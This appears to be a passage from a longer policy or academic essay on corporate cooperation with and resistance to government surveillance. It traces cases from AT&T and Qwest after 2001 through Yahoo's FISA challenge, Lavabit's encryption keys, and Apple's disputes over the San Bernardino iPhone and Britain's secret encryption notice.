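Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, described a secret room at a company building in San Francisco and produced internal documents about the equipment there. Optical splitters on AT&T's cables sent one copy of the internet traffic to its destination and another into the room. *Wider Spying Fuels Aid Plan for Telecom Industry*, a New York Times article copied by Forno (2007), reports that other former employees lent some support to his account. Two more described a similar room near St. Louis in a press report excerpted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF),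 a digital rights group. Klein's evidence showed that AT&T had built a way to copy traffic on a large scale, but he could not see how much of it the NSA kept or searched. NSA documents that the New York Times and ProPublica published in 2015 suggested that AT&T was an especially willing partner.

Verizon bought the long-distance carrier MCI in January 2006. According to the ACLU's *Lawmakers Confirm NSA Spying Program* (2006), three lawmakers said that MCI had taken part but Verizon had not. Verizon's denial did not mention MCI. In 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order requiring Verizon's business division, the former MCI, to hand over its call records daily. The order shows that Verizon was compelled to cooperate in 2013, but not what it did voluntarily in 2001.

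BellSouth probably did not take part. It said the NSA had never contacted it, and five lawmakers said officials had told them BellSouth supplied no call records. The inspector general's draft also fits BellSouth's denial. The NSA reportedly did not seek help from local carriers because they would mainly have given it domestic calls. USA Today was still right about the kind of data involved, since the records that two of the carriers supplied covered every call on their long-distance networks, including calls within the United States.

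### Qwest's refusal

Qwest received at least two requests, which later accounts often treat as one. The first came in February 2001, before the September 11 attacks. According to the Times article that Forno reposted, NSA officials wanted to install monitoring equipment on switches that mainly carried local calls. Qwest declined because it feared this was illegal without a court order. A government official said that the NSA had intended to single out only foreigners and that Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, had misunderstood the proposal.

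The second request, in the fall of 2001, was for customers' call records. According to a statement by Nacchio's lawyer, Herbert Stern, quoted in Nakashima and Eggen's *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11*, Nacchio asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process. Nacchio learned that it had none and did not want to seek any, Stern said, and concluded that the request violated telecommunications privacy law.

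According to USA Today's unnamed sources, Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take its proposal to the FISA court, and the agency refused because the court might not agree. It rejected a letter of authorization from the Attorney General's office for similar reasons. NSA representatives told Qwest that it was the only large carrier holding out, much as the Army had told ITT in 1945, and suggested that its reluctance might hurt its chances of getting classified work. Their account conflicts with the inspector general's description of the program as voluntary, and no public document shows which is right. Nacchio resigned in June 2002, and his successor ended the talks in late 2004.

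Qwest's record may be less consistent than this suggests. The inspector general's draft describes a "Company E", whose chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records for security at the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Talks continued into 2003, until the company's general counsel decided against helping. emptywheel's *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA*, a post on a national security blog, presumes that Company E was Qwest. If so, Nacchio agreed to at least one request, and the general counsel made the lasting refusal.

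In 2013 the Wall Street Journal reported that Qwest had helped the FBI and NSA monitor the content of emails and texts around Salt Lake City for up to six months. Michael Hayden, who was the NSA's director during the 2002 Winter Olympics there, denied any indiscriminate surveillance in a 2017 court declaration. The Salt Lake Tribune's *NSA conducted blanket surveillance of Salt Lakers during 2002 Games* (2017) reported that Thomas Drake, a former NSA executive, had contradicted him in the same lawsuit. The extent of Qwest's help with surveillance during the Olympics remains in dispute.

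### Nacchio's claim of retaliation

In April 2007 a Denver jury convicted Nacchio on 19 counts of insider trading and acquitted him on 23. Prosecutors had shown that he sold Qwest shares in April and May 2001 knowing, as investors did not, that the company depended on one-time sales to meet its forecasts. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $19 million and ordered him to forfeit about $52 million.

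Nacchio argued in his defense that he had expected secret government contracts to lift Qwest's revenue. On February 27, 2001, he went to NSA headquarters to discuss Groundbreaker, a project to modernize the agency's computer systems. Officials there also asked him to do something else, which he refused because he thought it was illegal. In July the NSA awarded the contract to other companies. CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?* reports that the trial judge would not let him argue that this was retaliation. According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, he could tell jurors that he had left the meeting optimistic about revenue from the NSA, but not what else had happened there.

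Prosecutors responded to the claim in a filing discussed in emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007). They said Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the Eagle Alliance, the group that won Groundbreaker. The NSA had evidently not shut Qwest out completely, but a supplier's share may have been worth much less than the contract Nacchio expected. Prosecutors also did not dispute in the filing that the NSA had made a request Qwest considered illegal.

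The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie", but the unnamed official quoted in the Times said only that he had misunderstood. emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007) points out that the official seems to concede that a request took place. It adds that such a misunderstanding could itself cause a contractor to lose business.

The appeals court never decided whether the government had retaliated. In *United States v. Nacchio* (2008), a Tenth Circuit panel upheld the exclusion of the classified evidence because it would not have cleared Nacchio even if everything he said about it was true. An insider must not trade while he has important information that he cannot disclose. Having secret good news does not excuse trading on secret bad news, and trading on both would have broken the rule twice. The panel ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly excluded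 an expert witness, but the full Tenth Circuit reheard the case and restored the conviction in February 2009.

The contract, which Nacchio valued at $200 million, was also too small to account for Qwest's problems. Even if Qwest had received the whole sum in 2001, it would have added less than 1% to the company's forecast revenue and covered a fifth of the $1 billion that Qwest cut from that forecast in September. This weakens his defense to insider trading, but it is little evidence of why the NSA chose another contractor.

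Public evidence supports the claim that the NSA asked Qwest for access in February 2001 and that Qwest declined on legal grounds. It has not been proven that Qwest lost the Groundbreaker contract because of this refusal. The order of events fits retaliation, but companies lose government contracts for many ordinary reasons. Qwest's refusal to supply call records after September 11 cannot have been the cause, since the NSA had already awarded the contract in July. Nacchio's conviction does not show that he invented the story, because the jury never heard it. There is no good evidence that officials prosecuted him to punish Qwest.

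### Retroactive immunity

The companies that cooperated risked lawsuits instead. By late 2007, the government and the carriers faced more than 40 lawsuits over the program. One sought $200 billion from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth, according to *Verizon says it isn't giving call records to NSA*, a newspaper report that became a court exhibit.

In January 2006, EFF filed the best-known case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, which drew on Klein's evidence, in San Francisco. The government intervened and argued that the case would expose state secrets, but Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss it in July 2006. He held that no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed the alleged dragnet was legal. The case had not reached trial, so the ruling concerned only allegations, but it left AT&T with a serious risk of losing.

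The carriers and the Bush administration then lobbied Congress for immunity. Officials argued that the intelligence agencies depended on private networks and that companies would hesitate in the next emergency if helping led to lawsuits. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director who had criticized the program, still thought responsibility lay with the government, not the companies. Opponents replied that Congress should not excuse companies that had broken the law. The 1978 statute already protected companies that had insisted on the proper documents, so the new immunity would mainly help those that had not.

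Congress granted the telephone companies retroactive immunity in the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. A court had to dismiss a lawsuit if the Attorney General certified that the company fell within one of several categories. The most important covered help with a counterterrorism program that the President had authorized between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007. The company also had to have received a written request stating that the President had authorized the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but the legality of the surveillance was no longer relevant.

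The Act did not require the determination to come from the Attorney General. In March 2004, after Justice Department lawyers found that the bulk collection of internet metadata was illegal, the White House counsel approved the program in the Attorney General's place. The NSA told the companies about the change in one set of letters. The companies therefore had some warning that the program's legal support had weakened, but the immunity could still cover them.

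A company could also win dismissal if it had given no help, and if secrecy required it, the judge could not reveal the ground for dismissal. The dismissal of *Hepting* in June 2009 therefore does not show whether AT&T took part. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

For later companies, the outcome made cooperation look less damaging than refusal. AT&T had legal costs, bad publicity and more than three years of uncertainty, but it paid no damages in *Hepting*. Qwest received nothing for being more careful about the law, and its former chief executive believed it had lost a contract as a result. In the earlier model's terms, Congress reduced the cost of complying after the companies had already complied. A future company could not be sure of the same immunity, though, because the Senate Judiciary Committee had refused to support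 it and the House had passed a bill without it.

Many companies seem to have drawn the narrower lesson that they should insist on a legal order before helping. Officials told the Times in 2007 that carriers were demanding stricter safeguards and in some cases refusing outright. The 2008 Act also let the government compel future assistance, including from the internet companies in its PRISM program, and protected companies that complied.

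Qwest was smaller than AT&T and in financial trouble when it declined to cooperate, which counts against the prediction that weaker companies align first. The case fits the prediction about courts and secrecy better. The big carriers cooperated based on letters while the program was secret, and at least one wanted a court order after it became public. Two carriers offered help before anyone asked, which resembles the alignment without threat that Schweller described, though their motive may have been patriotism rather than profit.

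## Yahoo and Lavabit against secret surveillance orders

Qwest could turn down the NSA's informal request in 2001 without breaking any law. A company that receives a legal order can challenge it before a judge, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt and fine it until it obeys. Obeying usually protects the company from customers' lawsuits. If the order is secret, the company can't seek public support for resisting it, so the judge is its only potential ally.

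Yahoo, then one of the world's largest internet companies, resisted secret surveillance orders in 2007 and lost in 2008. In 2013 Lavabit, an email service with a single owner, resisted for almost six weeks, then surrendered its encryption keys and closed.

### Yahoo's refusal

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that expired the following February. It allowed the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to issue directives ordering communications companies to help with surveillance of people "reasonably believed" to be outside the United States. The government did not need a warrant for each target. A company could ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to review a directive, and the government could ask the same court to enforce it.

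Justice Department official Matthew Olsen wrote in *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2008) that officials met Yahoo's lawyers before issuing any directives and came away expecting a refusal. Yahoo received the directives on November 8, 2007, and refused the same day to comply without a court order. It did not seek court review itself, so the government had to start the case and did so on November 21.

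Yahoo's letter of refusal made four objections:

- The surveillance could sweep in Americans who were abroad or who wrote to someone abroad, and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, normally requires a warrant.
- The court would review only part of the government's paperwork, would look only for clear error, and might do so after the surveillance had begun.
- Foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, when Yahoo thought the Constitution might require it to be the main one.
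- The law's immunity for companies might lapse with the law in February 2008, although a directive could last for a year.

Yahoo cited the lawsuits against the telephone companies and called the risk of liability unacceptable. A court order would remove that risk, so at this stage Yahoo may have wanted legal cover as much as it wanted to stop the surveillance.

Yahoo's conduct after the first ruling suggests that it cared about more than lawsuits and publicity. On April 25, 2008, Judge Reggie Walton (2008), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order Compelling Compliance with Directives*, upheld the directives and ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo now had the order it had asked for, which gave it cover against lawsuits, but it appealed anyway. It can hardly have hoped to impress its customers, because the government had told Yahoo's lawyers that they could not discuss the case for 25 years.

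Yahoo's lawyers had little time to prepare. They could read the 98-page opinion at the Justice Department on April 29, but could not take notes on a page that bore directly on what Yahoo would have to do. Their own copy arrived on May 5 with a letter demanding an answer that day. Yahoo appealed the same day. On May 6 it asked for a stay, a pause in the order during the appeal, and said it would not begin surveillance until the court ruled on that request.

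The court denied the stay on May 9. Yahoo (2008) told the court that it began complying on May 12, and by May 14 it had started surveillance on every account on the government's list that it could match to its own system.

### The threatened fine

The government asked for the fine on the day the court denied the stay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008) sought at least $250,000 for each day of refusal, with the amount doubling every week, but only if the court denied the stay and Yahoo still had not begun to comply 24 hours later. Yahoo could therefore pursue its appeal without paying a fine as long as it complied in the meantime. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, said in *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data* (2014) that courts often require compliance during an appeal.

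The total after *n* full weeks would have been

7 × $250,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

A Washington Post report in the NZ Herald put Yahoo's revenue for 2008 at $7.2 billion, which gives the following comparison.

| Weeks of refusal | Total fine | Compared with 2008 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $26 million | 0.4% |
| 8 | $446 million | 6% |
| 10 | $1.79 billion | 25% |
| 12 | $7.17 billion | Almost all of it |
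| 14 | $28.7 billion | Four times as much |

Yahoo's appeal ended 15 weeks after the court denied the stay. If Yahoo had refused to comply until then, it would have owed more than $50 billion. At a flat $250,000 a day, the same refusal would have cost about $26 million, which Yahoo could have afforded. The doubling made it impossible to hold out. A judge might have stepped in long before the total reached billions, but Yahoo could not count on that. The punishment *L* was a fixed sum in the earlier model, but here it grew with every week of the appeal, and Yahoo did not control the appeal's length.

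As the Post pointed out, securities law would also have required Yahoo to tell its shareholders about a large fine, even though the case was classified.

In 2014, the Justice Department defended the motion as a way to make Yahoo comply with a lawful order after the company had challenged it in court and lost. This describes the sequence fairly but omits that Yahoo had seen little of the government's case.

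### The court of review's decision

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the surveillance court, ruled against Yahoo on August 22, 2008. But it first rejected the government's argument that Yahoo could not rely on its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The court reasoned that the Protect America Act let a company challenge the legality of a directive and did not limit the grounds. A company can therefore defend people who could not sue for themselves because they will never learn that they were under surveillance.

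The court answered the main question in two steps in the opinion reproduced as FindLaw's *In re: Directives*. It first asked whether the government needed warrants. The Supreme Court had allowed some searches without a warrant, such as drug testing of railroad workers, when they served a special need beyond ordinary law enforcement. The court of review thought foreign intelligence qualified by analogy, because its purpose went well beyond catching criminals and waiting for warrants would probably cause the government to miss time-sensitive information.

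The surveillance still had to be reasonable, so the court weighed the government's interest in national security, which it considered an interest of the highest order, against the safeguards for privacy. The government had added some of these safeguards voluntarily. For example, before targeting an American abroad, the Attorney General had to find probable cause to believe that the person was an agent of a foreign power. Other rules limited what agencies could do with Americans' messages that they collected by accident. The court found these protections sufficient and stressed that Yahoo had presented "no evidence of any actual harm".

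Yahoo had little chance to find such evidence because the government had filed some of its procedures and arguments with the judges alone. In a post quoted in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*, two of Yahoo's lawyers wrote that they had never seen a January 2008 ruling on the procedures at issue, which might have helped them show how targeting errors could affect real people. They also could not test the government's assurance that it kept no database of Americans' messages collected incidentally. The court may have been right about the safeguards, but only the government could present a full factual case.

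Yahoo did not take the case to the Supreme Court. The court of review published an edited opinion in January 2009 and ordered the parties to keep the company's name secret. According to the Post's reporting, as summarized in ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, the government showed documents from the case to other technology companies, with the court's permission, to persuade them to hand over data. Those companies could therefore learn that resistance had failed, but Yahoo could not publicly tell them how it had argued or what it had been unable to see.

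### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit's unusually strong encryption had attracted more than 400,000 users. On June 28, 2013, a magistrate judge ordered the company to help the FBI record metadata for one account. The court kept the target's name secret, but a badly redacted document released in 2016 confirmed that it was Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had given journalists a large collection of classified documents shortly before the order.

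The dispute soon grew to involve every Lavabit user, because the company encrypted traffic between its servers and its customers with only five pairs of keys, one for each protocol it supported. Anyone with the private keys could read every customer's passwords and messages as they traveled over the network. The FBI could install its recording device without the keys, but the device would capture mostly unreadable data and could not pick out the target's. Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, agreed to the device but objected to giving up the keys.

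Levison first offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day order or when his schedule allowed, with daily updates for another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check what he supplied. On August 1, a judge ordered him to hand over the keys. The next day, he gave the FBI an 11-page printout of them in largely illegible 4-point type. The court then imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and two days later he provided usable keys. He closed Lavabit on August 8.

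The delay kept nearly six weeks of the target's data from the government. The closure limited the damage to other users, because there were no new messages for the keys to expose. It could not fully protect older traffic, since someone who had recorded it might in some circumstances have been able to decrypt it with the keys. The closure also drew attention to an order that Levison could not describe. He told users only that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people". But the closure also left them without their email service, at least until Levison relaunched Lavabit in 2017 with a design meant to make its keys impossible to hand over.

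The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014 without deciding whether the government can compel a company to surrender such keys. Judge Agee wrote for the court in *In re: Under Seal* (2014) that Lavabit had not made its main legal argument in the lower court. Levison had appeared there without a lawyer and offered a single sentence about the harm to his network. Lavabit had also conceded that the government was entitled to the information. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* notes that the opinion gives little hint of how the judges would have ruled on a properly presented challenge.

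Yahoo lost, but its experienced lawyers got a decision on the merits. Lavabit's defense was too scattered to get a ruling on the question that had led it to close. Closing was also a more realistic choice for Levison, who owned the whole company. Yahoo's managers could not have shut down a public company with billions in revenue to avoid monitoring a list of accounts, and few people would have expected them to.

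### After the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published NSA slides about PRISM, a program that collects foreign targets' communications from American internet companies under legal directives. The slides dated Microsoft's participation to September 2007, Yahoo's to March 2008, Google's to January 2009, Facebook's to June 2009 and Apple's to October 2012. Yahoo reported that it first complied with the contested directives in May 2008, so the March date cannot mark that compliance. A reader raised the discrepancy in a comment on Schneier on Security's *The Full Story of Yahoo's Fight Against PRISM* (2014). The slide may record a different milestone or be wrong.

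Most of the companies on the list joined after Yahoo lost, as one would expect if its defeat discouraged them from resisting. But the NSA decided when to approach each company, so the dates alone cannot establish that the defeat had this effect. The dates also do not indicate whether a company wanted to join.

The slides made the companies look like willing partners. *Yahoo's New Look into Secret Courts* observes that secrecy left firms publicly blamed for requests they could not say they had opposed. Yahoo had a court record of its resistance and now had a strong reason to publish it. Eight days after the first PRISM reports, it asked the surveillance court to release the case. The government agreed within two weeks that the motion could be public, and later allowed the release of Yahoo's name. Yahoo obtained more than 1,500 pages in September 2014. More followed in 2016, after what the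 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B* describes as a long dispute over redactions. The legal scholar Laura Donohue counted only six opinions from the two surveillance courts in the public domain between 1978 and 2012, and 88 by early 2021.

The companies also made technical changes quickly. In October 2013 the Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had secretly tapped the private cables connecting Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Google had already sped up its work on encrypting those links. Yahoo announced in November that it would encrypt its own and finished by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft made a similar promise. This encryption stops a secret tap but not a legal order, because the company still holds the keys. It pushed the government back toward asking the companies for data, and they could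 then examine each demand. Encryption on devices may also protect data from a legal order, because the company may be unable to undo it.

Companies also wanted to publish how many secret orders they received. Google had published counts of government data requests since 2010, and Twitter since 2012, but these transparency reports could not include orders from the surveillance court. Google and Microsoft asked that court in June 2013 for permission to publish the numbers, and Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn joined them in September. The five companies settled in January 2014 for the right to report broad ranges, such as 0 to 999 orders, with a six-month delay. Twitter thought this too restrictive, sued on its own and eventually lost.

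In December 2013 eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, formed Reform Government Surveillance to lobby for limits on bulk collection and for more openness. They backed what became the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic telephone records. The Act also required the surveillance court to appoint outside experts in significant new cases unless the court found this inappropriate, which partly addressed the one-sided process Yahoo had faced.

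In the model's terms, publicity raised both the trust a company could gain by resisting (*R*) and the trust it could lose by complying (*D*). Joint action also made it harder for the government to single out one company. The companies worked together on disclosure and legislation, but they did not jointly refuse any surveillance order, a step that would have exposed each of them to contempt of court.

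*Cooperation or Resistance?* attributes much of the change to money, since American companies lost foreign customers and found that a commitment to privacy helped their marketing. The timing supports this, although publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's first transparency report and Yahoo's lawsuit both came before the leaks. The commitment to privacy also had limits. In 2017, telecommunications companies successfully lobbied Congress to remove their privacy obligations to customers, with support from Facebook, Google, Twitter and Amazon.

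### Yahoo's email scanning in 2015

Yahoo provides the best test of the claim that publicity caused companies to resist. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software the previous year to search all its customers' incoming email for information specified by US intelligence officials. The New York Times then reported that a surveillance court had ordered the search. Yahoo searched for a digital signature linked to a foreign terrorist organization by adapting an existing filter for spam and child abuse images. According to Reuters, Yahoo's security team discovered the program in May 2015 and at first thought hackers had broken in. The company's security chief, Alex Stamos, left within weeks.

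Yahoo called the Reuters report misleading and said the scanning described in it did not exist on Yahoo's systems. The denial was in the present tense, which left open whether the scanning had existed in 2015. Other large companies said they had received no such demand or would fight one. The public record does not show the full scope of the order, and searching for one signature is much narrower than reading everyone's mail. Still, the software would have had to check the messages of people nobody suspected of anything.

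Publicity does not seem to have been the main cause of Yahoo's resistance. Yahoo fought in 2007, when it expected no public credit. It complied in 2015, after spending the previous year publicizing that fight, even though its reputation for resistance was valuable and a leak would be embarrassing. According to Reuters' sources, chief executive Marissa Mayer and other executives complied because they thought they would lose. The 2008 decision would have given them reason to think so, though it concerned targeted accounts and did not settle whether the government could order a search of all incoming mail. Yahoo had also changed chief executives since the first fight, so a change in managers' priorities may explain part of the difference.

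Publicity seems to have changed companies' public behavior more reliably than their responses to secret orders. But one company is a small sample, and successful secret resistance after 2013 might still be classified.

These cases support the prediction that companies align once the outcome looks settled. Yahoo's 2007 challenge also supports the prediction about access to courts, though it shows that secrecy does not always prevent resistance. Lavabit's resistance counts against the prediction that weak companies align first, but its poor defense shows how weakness can make resistance less effective.

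## Apple and encryption in the United States and Britain

Yahoo and Lavabit were technically able to carry out the orders they fought, so they had to obey or close once a court enforced those orders. Apple has designed some of its products so that it cannot read the data they hold. The US government in 2016 and the British government in 2025 each responded by demanding that Apple change the product, and Apple challenged both demands in court. Apple has been more accommodating in other cases. In China, a state-linked company runs its cloud service, and in October 2025 Apple removed an app at the US Justice Department's request.

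### The San Bernardino iPhone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police the same day. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c. The bureau had a search warrant and the consent of the county that owned the phone, but nobody knew the passcode.

The phone encrypted its files using both the passcode and a 256-bit number fused into the hardware during manufacturing. Investigators therefore had to guess the passcode on the phone itself and could not copy the files to a faster computer and guess it there. According to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application* (2016), someone had to type each guess by hand, and iOS, Apple's operating system, imposed a one-minute wait after the fifth wrong guess, which rose to an hour after the ninth. After the tenth, an optional auto-erase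 feature would destroy the key material, making the data permanently unreadable. The FBI suspected that this feature was on because the county had issued the phone with it on and the latest backup showed the same setting.

The FBI could not replace iOS with its own software, because an iPhone runs only software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature. On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable auto-erase, let the FBI submit passcode guesses electronically and remove every delay except the hardware's own. Apple could comply with a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and leave the stored data unchanged.

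According to Apple's security documentation, the hardware needed about 80 milliseconds per guess. At that speed, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes, and trying all one million six-digit ones about 22 hours. With an hour's wait after each guess, trying every four-digit passcode would take more than a year.

The order was also meant to confine the software to one phone. Apple would write the identifier of Farook's phone into the file so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could also keep the file on its own premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. Anyone who changed the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature. This largely addresses the concern that the FBI could reuse the file on other phones.

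Apple's better argument was that one order would lead to others. Once the code existed, its engineers could insert another identifier and sign the file again with little effort. In its motion, quoted in ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order*, Apple predicted that another prosecutor would seek a similar order within days: "Once the floodgates open, they cannot be closed." Apple also argued that it could not simply destroy the software after use. According to TechRadar's *Apple goes on the offensive against US authorities in iPhone case*, the company expected that it would have to log and preserve everything and that criminals would try to steal the tool. The prediction about other prosecutors was realistic, since Manhattan's district attorney said at the time that his office had 175 iPhones it could not open.

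### The All Writs Act

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court considered whether the company was too far removed from the case, whether the order was an unreasonable burden, and whether its help was necessary.

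Prosecutors argued that Apple met all three tests. They said that it had made the phone and still controlled its software, that writing code was its ordinary business and the government would pay, and that nobody else could sign the file. They added that Apple had obeyed many earlier orders to extract data from phones running older versions of iOS.

Apple replied that the telephone company had only had to use equipment it already had, whereas Apple would have to write new software, which would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. Good Morning America's *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case* (2016) quotes its lawyers' argument that the government was asking the courts for a "dangerous power" that Congress had withheld. Techdirt notes that Apple also argued, as a fallback, that forcing it to write the code would violate the First Amendment.

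Much of the industry supported Apple. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo joined one brief; Twitter, eBay and LinkedIn joined another; and Intel filed its own. So did AT&T, which had cooperated with the NSA after 2001. These companies had good reason to help a competitor, because a ruling against Apple would have applied to them too. Some relatives of the victims supported the government.

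Apple's legal position improved on February 29, when James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, ruled for the company in a drug case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*). He held that the All Writs Act could not give the government a power that Congress had considered and chosen not to grant. The ruling did not bind the California court. The phone in Brooklyn ran an older version of iOS, so Apple could have extracted the data without writing new software. Apple had routinely done this under similar orders and began to resist only after Orenstein, on his own initiative, questioned whether the law allowed them.

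The California case ended without a ruling. On March 21, the day before the hearing, prosecutors asked for a delay because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they said the method had worked, and Pym withdrew her order on March 29 (*Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the outside party was Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm.

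The Justice Department's inspector general later examined whether the FBI had misled Congress or the court when it said that only Apple could help. His March 2018 report found that the statements were accurate when officials made them, but that the FBI had not searched thoroughly before going to court. The head of one technical unit contacted a longtime vendor only shortly before prosecutors applied for the order, and the vendor was already about 90% of the way to a solution. The head of the unit leading the search was unhappy when the vendor succeeded, because the case against Apple could no longer go forward. The government's claim that it needed Apple was therefore weaker than the court could have known. The report also gives some support to Apple's suspicion that at least one official wanted the precedent as much as the data.

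### Britain's secret notice

Britain has a specific statute for the kind of demand that the FBI had to base on a law from 1789. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which orders it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The home secretary must first consult the company and consider whether compliance is technically feasible and what it would cost. The company must then comply and may not reveal that the notice exists. A notice can cover encryption that the company itself applied and can require action outside Britain.

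In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice the previous month requiring it to be able to view fully encrypted material anywhere in the world. The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' iCloud backups and photos, so it can hand over that data in response to a warrant. When a customer turns the feature on, only the customer's devices hold those keys.

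Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users on February 21. It told customers that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. The change affected ten categories of data, including backups, photos and notes. Passwords, health data and iMessage kept their end-to-end encryption, although an iCloud backup can include messages. Apple could not turn the feature off remotely for people who already used it and planned to make them turn it off themselves, but it had not set a deadline by late November 2026.

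Martin (2026) judges in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple "effectively complied" by withdrawing the feature. That seems right for new British users, whose stored data Apple can now decrypt, but Apple did not meet the reported demand for access to accounts abroad. The withdrawal was a partial exit, since British customers lost a protection but Apple kept selling phones in Britain. The announcement also alerted the public to an order that Apple could not legally mention.

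Apple also challenged the government's powers before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret and asked the tribunal to hold a hearing without listing it publicly. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called this "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. On April 7 they published the parties' names and the general subject of the claim, without confirming that Apple had received a notice. The civil liberties groups Privacy International and Liberty had filed their own complaint in March.

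Apple's most powerful ally was the US government. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote in February that forcing Apple to build a backdoor would be an "egregious violation" of Americans' privacy. President Trump compared the demand to what one hears about China. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the tribunal to oppose secrecy. According to a later letter from two of them, Britain let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but forbade it to discuss the details with Congress. On August 19, 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

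The United States helped Apple only while American data was at stake. The Financial Times reported on October 1 that Britain had issued a new order in September, and that Washington was no longer pressing it to back down. The new order reportedly covers only British users, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

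On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. In their judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) rejected the argument that official confirmation would damage national security. They inferred that the government had authorized the briefings behind earlier press reports, so confirmation would tell hostile actors little new (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

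After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson argued that a judge can authorize a search of a home, and that elected governments and judges, not company boards, should make decisions about public safety. This is a reasonable objection to letting a company's engineers decide which searches are possible, though it would be more persuasive if the government had not tried to keep its demand secret from the public.

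### Concessions in China and the removal of ICEBlock

In February 2018, after a new Chinese law required companies to store certain data inside the country, Apple transferred its mainland Chinese iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by a provincial government. It also moved the encryption keys for those accounts to China. Chinese authorities could then seek data through their own legal system and no longer had to go through American courts. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Chinese state employees managed the computers that held the data, though it found no proof that the government had read customers' data. Apple maintained that it controlled the keys and had not compromised security.

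Apple's customer notice describes Advanced Data Protection as available everywhere outside Britain, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* notes that Apple's support pages do not state whether accounts on the Chinese service can use it.

Apple has also removed apps under pressure. In October 2019, a day after a Chinese state newspaper criticized the company, Apple took down HKmap.live, which protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. Apple said people had used the app to target officers.

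Apple gave a similar reason in October 2025 for removing ICEBlock, an American app that let users report nearby sightings of immigration agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had contacted Apple that day to demand the removal and that Apple had complied. Officials argued that the app endangered agents and had recently linked such apps to a fatal shooting at an immigration office in Dallas. Joshua Aaron, the developer, compared the app to navigation apps that warn drivers about police and said the Constitution protected it. He sued federal officials that December.

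The safety concern may have been sincere, and Apple's rules allow it to remove dangerous apps. But while Apple had waited for a court order in 2016, this time it acted without one and announced no legal challenge. The removal came about six weeks after the same administration helped Apple in its dispute with Britain.

### Why Apple's response varied

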